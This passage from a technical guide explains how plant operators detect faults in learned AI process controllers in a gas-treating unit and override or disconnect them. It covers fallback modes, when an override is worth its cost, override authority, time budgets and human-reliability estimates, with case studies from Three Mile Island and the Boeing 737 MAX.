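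| 5. Announce | Tells the supervisor, the neighbouring units and the duty control engineer | A colleague assumes that the controller is off by accident and restarts it | The mode changes with no entry in the log |
| 6. Record | Notes the time, readings and reason, and saves the trends | The log mixes the operator's changes with the controller's | Engineers cannot reconstruct who or what moved the steam |
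| 7. Re-engage | Restarts the controller once the unit meets written criteria | The original fault is still there | The operator has to override again within hours |

If the gas is already close to its limit, the operator should disconnect the controller or shut the unit down first. Calls and log entries can wait a few minutes, but the operator should confirm right away that control has passed, because until then the controller may still be cutting steam.

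### Choosing the mildest sufficient override

Stronger overrides give up more of the controller's benefit and disturb the unit more. The gas-treating operator has five options, from mildest to strongest:

1. **Reject one move.** The setpoint stays where it is for one five-minute cycle. This suits a single odd move, but if the cause persists, the controller will propose the same move again.
2. **Clamp the output.** The operator narrows the controller's limits, for example by raising the minimum steam from 9 to 12 t/h. This suits a sound controller that is running too close to the alarm.
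3. **Disconnect one controller.** The PID loops carry on with setpoints from the operator. This suits a fault in the controller or its inputs.
4. **Disconnect every learned controller that affects the unit.** This suits a fault that several of them share, such as a bad analyser.
5. **Shut down.** This is for cases where the fallback cannot keep the unit safe, for example because the feed is too sour for it and the operator cannot reduce the flow.

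An override is sufficient only if it blocks every way the fault can cause harm. When an analyser freezes, rejecting one steam cut only delays the cut by five minutes. If the operator clamps the steam, the controller can still cut solvent flow to save pumping costs, based on the same frozen reading. Disconnecting the controller is therefore the mildest option that works.

Operators can use these options only if engineers have built them. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a learned system that directly controlled cooling at several Google data centres. Operators could leave AI control at any time, and the plant returned smoothly to its conventional rules. If the AI broke a safety constraint, the system automatically switched to a neutral state.

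Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, later ran a related system in two commercial facilities. The building's control software could switch safely between its usual rules and the learned agent, and could modify the agent's actions before passing them to the equipment. This protection is useful, but the screen should then show both the setpoint the AI requested and the one the equipment received. Otherwise the operator may credit the AI with good decisions that the control software made.

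### What happens when control passes

Each PID loop in the gas-treating unit can run in manual, automatic or remote mode. In remote mode, it takes its setpoint from the learned controller. Disconnecting the learned controller should switch both loops from remote to automatic, but the operator still has to check which setpoint each loop is now using.

A loop that holds its last setpoint avoids a sudden change but preserves the controller's mistake. If the controller had cut steam to 10 t/h, the steam will stay at 10 t/h. Other loops return to a setpoint that somebody entered earlier, perhaps weeks ago. Yokogawa's *FVX110 User Manual* describes a PID block that switches to automatic when its incoming setpoint signal goes bad, and continues on the setpoint that the user had entered. If the bad signal comes from a supervising computer, the block's configuration determines which mode it switches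 to. Because two loops on one screen may respond differently to the same failure, the operator should read both setpoints after any transfer.

A transfer is bumpless if the valve doesn't jump when the mode changes. McMillan (2015), in *What Is the Definition of PID Bumpless Transfer?*, gives a simple equation for it:

*b* = *m*₀ − *K*·*e*

Here *m*₀ is the valve position before the switch, *K* the loop's gain, *e* the gap between setpoint and measurement, and *b* the starting value that the loop adds to its response. Suppose an operator is holding the steam valve 55% open by hand. The flow is 11 t/h, the setpoint is 12.5 t/h, and the gain is 4 percentage points per t/h. The gap of 1.5 t/h contributes 6 points, so *b* is 49. When the operator switches to automatic, the loop's output is 49 + 6 = 55%, which matches the valve's current position, and the loop then opens the valve gradually.

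Plants use the term in two ways. An engineer quoted by McMillan estimated that 99% of the usage at the engineer's own plants implied a second feature, in which the setpoint also changes to match the current measurement. In the example, the setpoint would become 11 t/h and the loop would stay there. An operator who expected it to climb to 12.5 would see steady readings while the unit had too little steam. The operator can avoid this by entering the fallback setpoint after the switch and watching the flow reach it. If a sudden increase would take steam from other units, engineers can limit how fast the setpoint moves.

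Another problem is integrator windup, in which a PID loop's accumulated error may keep growing when its output can no longer affect the process. Suppose the steam valve sticks and the flow stays 2 t/h below its setpoint for ten minutes. If the loop adds 3 percentage points per minute for each t/h of error, it accumulates 60 points. When the valve comes free, it opens much too far, and the flow has to stay above its setpoint for some time before the accumulated error cancels out.

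The course notes *Integral Windup and Bumpless Transfer* warn that windup can also occur when an operator moves a valve by hand. They recommend limiting the calculated output to what the valve can deliver and feeding the valve's measured position back to the controller. Operators can recognise windup from a large gap between the loop's output and the measured position.

The learned controller can develop a similar fault while it is disconnected. Suppose it calculates each move from its own last request. If that request was 10 t/h and the fallback is now running the unit at 12.5 t/h, reconnecting the controller could drop the steam setpoint by 2.5 t/h at once, ten times the largest move that the console card allows. For PID loops, the standard remedy is a tracking mode, which the software company MathWorks describes. While the plant is in manual, the controller keeps adjusting its internal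 state to follow the operator's output, so it starts from that output when it takes over again. A learned controller needs an equivalent, and engineers should test it before anyone relies on it.

### Confirming who has control

Mode confusion means believing that a controller is in one mode when it is in another. The trade magazine Control describes a control loop that nearly burnt a fired heater, a furnace that heats a process fluid. During a busy start-up, the measured temperature went off the top of its scale, which should have triggered an automatic change to a default mode. The loop went to manual instead, and nobody noticed. It held its last output, which supplied enough fuel to keep the temperature rising.

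A change in the button's colour is therefore weak evidence that the operator has taken control. The gas-treating operator should read the mode of both loops on the live screen, enter the fallback setpoints, and check that the controller does not overwrite them in its next five-minute cycle. The measured flows should then move towards those setpoints.

The heartbeat signal doesn't help here, because it may continue after the controller is disconnected. A better signal is the one that shows which PID loops will accept a setpoint from the controller. ABB's *Model predictive control technology demystified* lists it among the data that a DCS exchanges with an external controller. After a successful disconnection, neither loop should accept a setpoint from the controller.

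### Other controllers that keep running

Disconnecting one controller doesn't stop the others. Suppose a second learned controller sets the feed rate to the gas-treating unit and raises it whenever the outlet analyser shows clean gas. If that analyser has frozen at 2 ppm, the controller will keep sending more gas to a unit that is already performing poorly. When the operator reduces the feed by hand, the controller will raise it again, so on the screen the operator's change will seem to work and then fade over the next few minutes.

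A partial override can cause a similar conflict. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, review designs that blend a learned controller with a trusted one:

*u* = (1 − *σ*)·*u*(learned) + *σ*·*u*(trusted)

The weight *σ* rises from 0 to 1 as the system approaches a safety limit. If *σ* is 0.5 and the learned controller signals a 0.25 t/h cut in steam while the trusted one signals a 0.25 t/h increase, the steam flow doesn't change. Jäger and colleagues mention such cancellation as one reason blended designs are hard to prove safe, and they chose clean switching for their own system, which they tested on a mobile robot. A clean disconnection is also easier for operators to understand than a shared setpoint.

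People may also struggle to override automation that they barely understand. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites the Boeing 737 MAX, whose MCAS software automatically adjusted the stabiliser and sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. Pilots had received little information or training about MCAS, and they hesitated or struggled to override it in emergencies. The paper lists this among the causes of two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019.

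CISA and its partner agencies recommend an inventory of all AI components and everything that depends on them. The useful part for the operator is a short list of the controllers that can affect the unit, the sensors they share, and which controllers to disconnect together. The agencies also want sites to write the steps for bypassing or replacing an AI system into their existing safety and incident procedures, where an operator under pressure is more likely to look.

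### How sure the operator needs to be

Operators seldom know for certain that a controller is wrong. Let *p* be the probability that it is, *c* the cost of a needless override and *L* the loss that a justified override avoids. Overriding is worthwhile on average when

*p*·*L* > (1 − *p*)·*c*

which rearranges to

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *L*)

Suppose a needless disconnection costs $20,000, mainly because the site reduces output until the unit has settled, and a justified one avoids a loss of $1,000,000. Disconnecting then saves money on average if the probability that it is justified is above 20,000/1,020,000, or about 2%. Of 50 disconnections at that probability, 49 would be needless and would cost $980,000 in total, while the other would save $1,000,000.

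This 2% threshold is far below the confidence at which most people would say something is wrong, so even weak alerts are worth acting on. Only 9% of the alerts from the monitor on the gas-treating controller were real, but that is still well above the threshold. If each real alert marked a separate fault, disconnecting the controller at every alert would do more good than harm on average.

A quick independent check would still prevent many needless overrides. If a check of the kind described earlier also finds a problem, the chance that the alert is real rises to 63%, and the operator should disconnect the controller. If it finds none, the chance falls to about 2%, which is close to break-even, so the operator could reasonably choose a milder override and keep watching.

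Milder overrides have lower thresholds because they cost less. Raising the minimum steam for an hour might cost $50. Even if this avoided only a tenth of the loss, it would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.05%.

Operators should not have to do this arithmetic during an upset, and the inputs are rough. If *L* could be anywhere from $200,000 to $5,000,000, the threshold ranges from 9% down to 0.4%. Engineers can use the rule in advance to decide which signs should trigger an override, and operators can then act on those signs.

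### When the fallback is the greater danger

The rule works only if the fallback is safe, meaning that a needless override wastes some money but does no other harm. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, operators overrode an automatic system that was responding correctly, which led to severe damage to the reactor core.

Equipment failures started the accident. A relief valve then opened as intended but failed to close, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean the valve was shut. The emergency cooling system started automatically and pumped in water at 1,000 gallons per minute. The operators cut this to less than 100.

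The operators at Three Mile Island cut back the emergency cooling because they were used to keeping the water in one vessel, the pressuriser, at a specified level, and they feared that the system was filling up completely. The President's Commission on the accident concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with a valve stuck open, if they had left the emergency cooling alone.

In such a case, *c* has to include the harm an override causes when the automation is right. The commission estimated that the accident would cost between $1 billion and $1.86 billion if the owner could restore the plant. If, for illustration, overfilling the system would have caused $10 million of damage and *c* was $1 billion, the threshold would be 1,000/1,010, or 99%. The operators would have needed to be nearly certain that the automation was wrong, and their evidence came from a level reading and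 a light that were both misleading.

The threshold also rises when the fallback fixes only part of the problem, because *L* is then smaller. If the fallback is as harmful as the controller's mistake, *L* is zero and no probability justifies the override. For example, if the gas-treating unit's feed contained 2% hydrogen sulphide, the fallback settings might not clean it either, so disconnecting the controller might achieve little unless the operator also cut the feed.

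Three Mile Island therefore supports different override rules for different systems. An operator should be quick to override a learned controller that saves steam, because a mistaken override usually just raises the steam bill. Reducing or blocking a protective system, such as emergency cooling or the safety instrumented system, should require much stronger evidence, and a written procedure should specify that evidence.

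Operators had made a similar mistake before. In 1977, at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, a relief valve of the same kind stuck open and operators interfered with the emergency cooling. That reactor was at only 9% power, somebody closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes, and there were no serious consequences. The reactor's manufacturer and the regulator both investigated, but neither told other plants what operators should have done. A site should therefore send its record of each override to everyone who runs a similar controller, even when no harm resulted.

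### Authority to override

The console card lets the operator disconnect the controller without asking. That matters because, as CISA and its partners warn, problems with AI in direct control can escalate before operators are even aware of them. The agencies recommend set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems. For the gas-treating controller, the operator might have to disconnect it whenever one of these occurs:

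- The outlet and pipeline analysers differ by 0.3 ppm or more.
- The outlet reading stays perfectly flat for 30 minutes while steam changes by more than 1 t/h.
- The heartbeat stops.
- The feed leaves the operating envelope.
- Any known failure on the console card appears.

The DCS can act on some of these by itself, which is better still. A list can't cover every fault, so the operator should also be free to disconnect the controller on judgement alone.

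Formal authority to override a controller is of little use if operators fear using it. EDPS cites Poland's employment service, which from 2014 to 2019 used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Staff could officially override it, but some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Although a refinery is a very different workplace, a plant manager who asks why the controller was off all night can deter operators in the same way.

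In *Staying on Top of Automation* (2024), Daeunert, a former safety manager of the Frankfurt airport control tower, imagines a system that works flawlessly for months and then recommends something disastrous. If the operator follows the recommendation, managers will ask why a trained professional didn't see the error. If the operator rejects it and things go badly, they will ask why the company bought the system.

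A site can avoid this only by judging the decision on the evidence available at the time. With a threshold of 2%, operators who follow the rule perfectly may still make many overrides that prove needless. If each one leads to a reprimand, operators will wait until they are nearly certain before overriding. A good-faith override should carry no penalty, whatever the outcome. Managers should still count needless overrides, because a large number may mean that a monitor needs adjusting or operators need more practice with the controller.

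Targets, like penalties, can discourage staff from overriding automated decisions. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued automated debt notices to welfare recipients, management's targets favoured the number of notices over their accuracy, and according to EDPS many employees processed the notices without proper review. A bonus for keeping the learned controller running 98% of the time would similarly discourage operators from switching it off.

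Authority over safety functions should be narrower. Any operator should be able to shut the unit down, since that normally adds protection. Bypassing an interlock or part of the safety instrumented system should require approval from a named person outside the control room, a time limit, and a substitute protection such as a second person watching a separate gauge. AI systems should not be able to bypass these protections. Some bypasses are legitimate, for example while technicians test a sensor, but an operator in the middle of an upset is poorly able to judge whether one is safe.

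### Running on the fallback and switching back

The fallback usually looks inefficient. *Switching off*, in The Chemical Engineer, explains that multivariable control can keep a process close to its changing limits by adjusting it every minute, which even the best operator can't match. A learned controller that runs the gas-treating unit on little steam relies on similarly frequent corrections, so an operator who holds the same settings by hand will have too little margin when the feed changes. The fallback's 12.5 t/h of steam includes the margin the operator needs, and the extra cost is part of *c*.

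That cost creates pressure to restart the controller early. Control engineers have given more thought to switching away from a learned controller than to switching back. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) discusses Simplex, a design in which a decision module switches from an advanced controller to a simpler, trusted one. In the traditional version, the trusted controller then stays in charge permanently, and as of 2019 there was relatively little work on returning control to the advanced one.

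Later designs add a minimum dwell time, which is how long the trusted controller must run before the advanced one may return. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains that switching too often can make a system unstable even if each controller is stable by itself. The gas-treating unit has a 30-minute delay, so readings taken ten minutes after the switch to the trusted controller still reflect the learned controller's decisions. A dwell time of two hours, or four times the delay, is a reasonable starting point.

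The criteria for reconnecting the controller should also be stricter than those for disconnecting it. If the operator disconnects it when the analysers differ by 0.3 ppm and reconnects it as soon as they differ by 0.29 ppm, a little noise could force repeated switching. Requiring agreement within 0.1 ppm for the full two hours prevents this. At reconnection, the unit should have enough margin for the fallback to recover it if the controller fails again. Jäger and colleagues automate the same principle by letting their robot use its learned controller only while the trusted one could still bring it back to safety.

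Who decides whether to restart the controller should depend on what went wrong. If a blocked sample line gave the controller false readings and a technician has cleared the line, the operator and shift supervisor can restart the controller together. If the controller itself was at fault, or nobody knows what happened, it should stay off until engineers have tested it again.

Jang and colleagues propose a way to run that test. Before approving a controller, engineers write a contract that sets out the range of operating conditions, the highest acceptable probability of failure, the statistical confidence required and the fallback. They then test the controller on scenarios they did not use when searching for weaknesses. The default failure limit is 5%, which seems too lenient for a unit where a 2% chance of a fault justifies an override. Because these tests run in simulation, a controller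 that passes should still spend time in advising mode on the real unit.

### One override from start to finish

At 13:10 the outlet analyser in the gas-treating unit freezes at 2.0 ppm. Steam is at 12 t/h and solvent at 105 m³/h. Because the frozen reading indicates clean gas, the learned controller starts cutting steam by 0.25 t/h every five minutes. By 13:50, after eight cuts, steam is down to 10 t/h.

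The operator begins the hourly scan at 13:50 and notices that the outlet reading has not changed for 40 minutes. The pipeline analyser shows 2.3 ppm. Two of the preset triggers now apply, so the operator can act without first working out what has gone wrong.

The operator first reduces the feed by 10%, which helps at once, whereas more steam will take half an hour to have any effect. At 13:52 the operator disconnects the learned controller. Both loops switch to automatic and hold their last setpoints, so the operator enters the fallback values of 110 m³/h and 12.5 t/h. The DCS raises the steam setpoint gradually, by 0.5 t/h per minute, to avoid disturbing other units.

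The controller's next cycle comes at 13:55, and neither setpoint reverts. But by 13:57 the feed has risen most of the way back, because the feed controller uses the same frozen analyser and is still responding to a reading of 2.0 ppm. The operator disconnects the feed controller too and reduces the feed again, and this time it stays down.

The operator then calls the shift supervisor, the upstream unit, the duty control engineer and an instrument technician, and logs the times, both analyser readings, the two disconnections and the reason for them. The site's software logs the AI under its own identity, as CISA and its partners advise, so engineers can later separate its eight steam cuts from the operator's changes.

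The gas keeps getting worse for a while. In this unit, each t/h of steam changes the outlet gas by about 0.6 ppm, so the steam cut to 10 t/h would raise it to about 3.2 ppm at 14:20 if the feed were unchanged. With less feed, the pipeline reading peaks at 2.9 ppm. An operator who had forgotten the delay might think the override had failed and switch the controller back on. The 3 ppm alarm would not help, because it uses the frozen outlet analyser. The operator therefore watches the pipeline analyser until it falls below 2 ppm, at about 14:30.

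The technician clears a blocked sample line at 15:00, and from 15:10 the two analysers agree within 0.1 ppm. At 16:10 the operator puts the learned controller in advising mode and compares its proposals with the fallback for an hour. The proposals look sensible, and the controller is tracking the actual setpoints of 110 m³/h and 12.5 t/h. By 17:10 the analysers have agreed for two hours and the feed is inside the operating envelope, so the operator and supervisor reconnect the learned controller. They leave the feed controller off for another hour so that there is one fewer possible cause to investigate if the gas rises again.

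## Whether an override can come in time

The operator in that example had time to spare, because the gas got worse slowly. Faster faults don't allow this. Engineers can work out beforehand which faults leave an operator enough time by drawing up a time budget, which compares the time before harm with the time needed to notice, decide, act and have the process respond:

margin = (limit − alert level) / rate of rise − total time needed

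Suppose the learned controller that sets the feed rate misreads a flow meter and sends far too much gas into the gas-treating unit. Hydrogen sulphide in the treated gas rises by 0.1 ppm a minute, so it reaches the 4 ppm limit 10 minutes after the 3 ppm alarm. The operator has to disconnect the feed controller and cut the feed, because extra steam would take 30 minutes to help. The table shows what happens to the gas at each step.

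| Step | Minutes | Gas afterwards, alarm at 3 ppm | Gas afterwards, alert at 2.5 ppm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyser reports the rise | 2 | 3.2 ppm | 2.7 ppm |
| Operator notices | 1 | 3.3 ppm | 2.8 ppm |
| Operator diagnoses the fault | 3 | 3.6 ppm | 3.1 ppm |
| Operator cuts the feed | 1 | 3.7 ppm | 3.2 ppm |
| Gas stops rising | 4 | 4.1 ppm | 3.6 ppm |

The override steps take 11 minutes, but the 3 ppm alarm leaves only 10, so an override that starts with the alarm comes a minute late. An alert at 2.5 ppm gives 15 minutes, which leaves 4 to spare. Only 5 of the 11 minutes depend on the operator, so training can't shorten the other 6.

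The margin also depends on how fast the fault develops. If the gas rises by 0.2 ppm a minute, the 2.5 ppm alert gives only 7.5 minutes. The alert comes early enough only if the gas rises no faster than 1.5 ppm in 11 minutes, or about 0.14 ppm a minute. Engineers should therefore base the budget on the largest moves that a learned controller's limits allow, even if it has never made them.

### What the average hides

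Diagnosis is the least certain step. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2012), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, warn analysts to expect operators to differ widely in how long it takes. Suppose ten operators take 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 10 minutes to diagnose the feed fault. The average is 3 minutes, as in the budget. The 2.5 ppm alert leaves 7 minutes for diagnosis, so nine operators would finish in time and one would be three minutes late. A budget based on the average would show a four-minute margin and miss the 10% failure rate.

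Three minutes may also be optimistic. In the formaldehyde-plant experiment described earlier, students without AI support took about six minutes to make the main adjustment for each of the two nitrogen faults, whereas the budget allows five minutes in total to notice, diagnose and act.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) treats slowness and error as separate ways to fail. NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, published in 2022, combines them as

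*P* = 1 − (1 − *P*c)·(1 − *P*t)

where *P*t is the probability that the time required exceeds the time available, and *P*c is the probability of a mistake when there is enough time. To find *P*t, analysts compare the whole spread of both times instead of their averages. If one operator in ten is too slow and 5% of those with enough time choose the wrong action, *P* is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5%. Mistakes that people make because they feel rushed belong in *P*c, so a tight budget can raise both terms.

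### Turning conditions into an error probability

Human reliability analysis estimates how likely people are to fail at a task under given conditions. SPAR-H, a simplified method developed for the NRC, starts with a 1% chance of error for diagnosis and 0.1% for a simple action. The analyst multiplies each figure by factors for available time, stress, complexity, training, procedures, display quality, fitness for duty and work processes. In the worksheets from Kelly and Boring's course *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (2009), high stress doubles the chance of error and extreme stress multiplies it by five. Poor displays multiply it by ten, and low training multiplies it by ten for diagnosis and three for action.

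The table applies these numbers to the feed fault.

| Conditions | Diagnosis error | Action error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 ppm alert, high stress, all else normal | 2% | 0.2% | 2% |
| Same, but barely enough time to diagnose | 20% | 0.2% | 20% |
| Enough time, but little training | 20% | 0.6% | 21% |
| Enough time, little training and a poor display | 67% | 6% | 73% |

Simple multiplication in the last row would give a diagnosis error of 0.01 × 2 × 10 × 10, or 200%, which is impossible. When three or more factors make performance worse, analysts therefore use

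*P* = *p*·*C* / (*p*·(*C* − 1) + 1)

where *p* is the starting probability and *C* the product of the factors.

The answer can depend heavily on how "barely adequate" time is defined. With the 3 ppm alarm, the operator has 2 minutes for a diagnosis that takes 3 on average. The worksheet treats about two-thirds of the normal time as barely adequate, which gives the 20% in the second row. Whaley and colleagues define barely adequate time as exactly the time required and anything less as inadequate, in which case failure is certain. Under their definition, 2 minutes is enough only if "required" refers to a fast operator rather than an average one.

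THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, is older and more detailed. Alan Swain and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories developed it for the NRC by the early 1980s. The analyst breaks a task into steps, looks up an error probability for each in a set of tables, adjusts it for stress and experience, and adds up the probabilities of every path that ends in failure. Suppose, for illustration, that the tables give 0.3% for forgetting to disconnect the feed controller and 0.1% for cutting the wrong flow. If stress multiplies both by five, the chance of at least one error is about 2%.

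A supervisor who checks the work may catch the error. If the supervisor misses 10% of errors when checking independently, the combined failure rate is 0.2%. But two people in one control room tend to share assumptions, and THERP has five levels of dependence to allow for this. At the moderate level, the supervisor's chance of missing the error becomes (1 + 6 × 0.1)/7, or 23%, and the combined rate more than doubles to about 0.5%.

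THERP shows which step needs attention, whereas SPAR-H is faster and easier to use on a task that nobody has broken into steps. The two methods can give different results. Swain's figures for nuclear control rooms imply a 90% chance of a correct diagnosis within 10 minutes and 99% within 40. The 2.5 ppm alert leaves 7 minutes for diagnosis, so these figures imply a failure rate above 10%, compared with 2% from SPAR-H. Even if the results agreed, that would be weak confirmation, because the SPAR-H probabilities derive from THERP.

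NRC has acknowledged that human reliability methods rest on different assumptions and often produce different results. In 2014 it published the lessons of an international study that compared several methods' predictions with the performance of licensed reactor crews in a simulator at Halden, Norway. The study is useful evidence about how trained crews handle reactor faults, but it doesn't establish how well the methods predict failures to catch an AI system's mistakes.

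THERP and SPAR-H predate learned controllers. The closest SPAR-H category for a frozen analyser is probably a misleading display, which multiplies the probability of a wrong diagnosis by 50, to 50%, before any other factor is applied. IDHEAS-ECA fits AI supervision better because it has factors for unfamiliar situations, unreliable information and how transparent a system is to its users. The human-error data that NRC collected for it include simulator results, operating records and expert judgement. To adapt any of these methods to AI, researchers would need to measure how often qualified operators catch seeded failures and how long they take.

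### The one-in-ten credit

Engineers at process plants often skip these calculations and assume that operators fail to respond correctly to an alarm one time in ten. They use this number in layer of protection analysis, which multiplies the frequency of a fault by the failure probability of each independent protection. If the feed fault happens once a year, the operator fails one time in ten, and the safety instrumented system fails one time in a hundred, the harm should occur once in 1,000 years.

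Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), in *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, lets a site claim that an alarm and the operator's response reduce risk by a factor of up to ten as a low-integrity safety function. If the site claims more, the whole arrangement, including the operator, counts as a safety instrumented system and has to meet the stricter standard for such systems. HSE gives no figure for the operator's own reliability. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reports that some companies gave alarms no credit for reducing risk, while others allowed a factor of up to 100.

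Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), three consultants who favour the credit, attach strict conditions to it in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*. They require written instructions, training for every operator who might have to respond, and regular drills or another form of validation. They measure the time allowed from when the gas reaches the alert level to the last moment an action can still work. For the 2.5 ppm alert, that is 15 minutes minus the 4-minute process response, or 11 minutes. They also fix the decision time at 5 minutes for simple units and 10 for complex ones.

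The gas-treating operator would need 9 minutes in a simple unit and 14 in a complex one, including 2 minutes for the analyser, 1 for noticing and 1 for action. The alert fails the test if the unit counts as complex. To gain the three extra minutes needed, engineers would have to lower the alert threshold to 2.2 ppm, so close to the normal 2 ppm that ordinary fluctuations would keep setting it off. Bridges and colleagues also usually want the response time to be no more than half the time before harm, here 7.5 minutes, and the operator would exceed that even in a simple unit.

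Two further conditions exclude many AI failures. The credit doesn't apply to novel faults, and a learned controller can fail in ways that aren't on the console card. The alarm must also be independent of whatever caused the problem, which rules out the 3 ppm alarm when the outlet analyser freezes.

The best plant data in the paper come from 98 drills at three companies in the United States, Canada and Malaysia. A supervisor or engineer handed an operator a card naming a critical alarm and timed the response. Every operator responded correctly within the time allowed. Average response times ranged from 2 to 7 minutes depending on the alarm, and the limits ranged from 10 to 30 minutes. If the 98 drills are comparable, they suggest a failure rate below about 3%. The results for any single alarm are much weaker evidence, because some alarms had only five drills. Operators who fail 45% of the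 time would still pass all five drills about 5% of the time.

The card also removed the hardest part of the job, because operators didn't have to notice the alarm or consider whether a controller that looked normal was wrong. Between about 20% and 74% of the Berlin students accepted a first wrong diagnosis, which doesn't support assuming a rate of one in ten.

Bridges and colleagues also offer a formula for sites without drill data. It starts from an error rate of 0.08%, which the analyst multiplies by factors similar to those in SPAR-H and by

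(250/*n*)^0.6 + 0.4·(*n*/1000)²

where *n* is how many times a year each operator practises the response or uses it for real. One practice a year gives an error rate of 2.2% if everything else is ideal. The paper's table describes inaccurate procedures (a factor of 20) and slight fatigue (a factor of 2) as normal for the process industry, and together they raise the rate to 88%. That is hard to reconcile with 98 successful drills. Either the drills were much easier than real events, or the three companies were unusually good, or the factors are too harsh. A site that wants to claim the credit should run its own drills with seeded AI failures, and should start the clock when the failure starts.

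### Alarm floods, surprise and haste

A time budget for one alarm holds only if the operator is free to deal with it. A plant upset can set off dozens of alarms within minutes, called an alarm flood. In the 92-person simulator study by Amazu and colleagues, one group saw alarms ranked by importance and another saw them unranked. The ranked group made significantly fewer errors during an 18-minute scenario with a flood, but error rates didn't differ significantly in the two scenarios with few alarms. Ranking therefore seems to help most when operators have the least time to sort alarms themselves.

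Instructions were less effective in the same experiment. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that a supervisor advised participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm alone during the flood, and none of them did. One participant pressed the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a display, because both buttons were blue. Experienced operators might have ignored the minor alarms more easily than these students. Still, telling operators to ignore other alarms may not free their attention for the AI system.

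Some participants turned to the AI aid only when they realised they had no time to work through the procedure, which was also when they had the least time to check its advice. This is a sensible way to save time if the aid is sound, but time pressure also makes operators more dependent on an aid that has caused the problem or shares the faulty controller's inputs.

Startle is a brief, involuntary reaction to something sudden. Surprise lasts longer, because the person has to work out why events don't match expectations. In a 2013 experiment, Casner, Geven and Williams gave 18 airline pilots abnormal events in a simulator, both in the familiar form used in training and in less predictable circumstances. The pilots responded appropriately and much alike to the familiar form, but their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly when the same events came unexpectedly. The experiment doesn't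 separate startle from surprise, but it suggests that announced drills give too low an estimate of both the average response time and its spread.

SPAR-H accounts for such effects only through its stress factor. Whaley and colleagues reserve the "extreme" stress level, which multiplies the error rate by five, for situations where most people would perform drastically worse. They consider this likely when the stress starts suddenly and lasts. An analyst who assumes "high" stress instead will get an error rate less than half as large.

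### The assumption behind the 737 MAX

In its safety assessment of MCAS, the 737 MAX software that pushed the nose down before two fatal crashes, Boeing assumed that if the software acted wrongly, pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within seconds. Pilots already had a procedure for a stabiliser that moves by itself, which included switching off its electric motor.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests for this assessment had moved the stabiliser without simulating the sensor fault that could trigger MCAS. The test pilots therefore didn't experience the fault's other effects, such as a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude. Boeing had in effect used their response to a single problem to predict how pilots would respond to several at once.

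On the Lion Air flight in October 2018, a single faulty sensor kept triggering MCAS. The crew repeatedly brought the nose back up but never switched off the stabiliser motor. The day before, another crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off the motor and landed safely, with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. The correct response was possible, but the design was safe only if crews could be relied on to make it.

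The Ethiopian Airlines crew in March 2019 did use the switches. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air made the fallback, the manual trim wheel, too hard to turn. The crew restored electric power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off. The two accidents killed 346 people.

Refineries usually allow minutes to respond where Boeing allowed seconds, but they can make the same two mistakes. They can time operators on an isolated fault and apply the result to an upset with many alarms, and they can test the fallback only from normal running. In the gas-treating budget, the fallback has to work when the gas is at 3.6 ppm and the column is receiving too much feed, so engineers should test it from that state.

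Boeing's redesign of MCAS reduced what pilots had to do. The system now compares two sensors, acts only once each time it detects a problem, and can't push the nose down harder than the pilots can counter by pulling back on the control column.

### When the budget fails

A plant can make similar changes. The table shows how three of them affect the gas-treating budget when diagnosis takes the expected 3 minutes and when it takes 10.

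| Change | Time available | Time needed | Margin | Margin if diagnosis takes 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (alarm at 3 ppm) | 10 min | 11 min | −1 min | −8 min |
| Alert at 2.5 ppm | 15 min | 11 min | 4 min | −3 min |
| Feed controller limited to half the rate | 20 min | 11 min | 9 min | 2 min |
| Automatic feed cut at 3 ppm | 10 min | 6 min | 4 min | 4 min |

Triggering the existing alert sooner is usually the cheapest change, but it causes more false alarms. Engineers may gain more time by basing the alert on an earlier sign of trouble. For the feed fault, that could be a mismatch between the feed meter and the flow leaving the upstream unit, which would appear before the gas got worse.

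Rate limits slow the fault. If the feed controller can raise the feed only half as fast, and the gas then rises half as fast, the operator has twice as long to respond, but the controller also responds more slowly to real changes. The console card already limits steam cuts to 3 t/h in an hour, and each t/h changes the outlet gas by about 0.6 ppm, so steam cuts can raise the gas by at most 1.8 ppm an hour. That leaves 33 minutes between the alarm and the limit, which isn't enough if the operator only restores the steam, because the 30-minute delay brings the total to 37 minutes. The procedure should therefore require the operator to cut the feed first.

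Automatic fallback saves the time an operator would need to notice the problem, diagnose it and act. In this unit, besides starting conventional control, it has to disconnect the feed controller and cut the feed, because the fallback steam setting would take too long to work. It should also use an analyser that the learned controllers don't read. False triggers are the main cost. At the $20,000 assumed earlier for a needless disconnection, one a month would cost $240,000 a year. The screen should announce the switch clearly so that the operator doesn't mistake it for another fault and reverse it.

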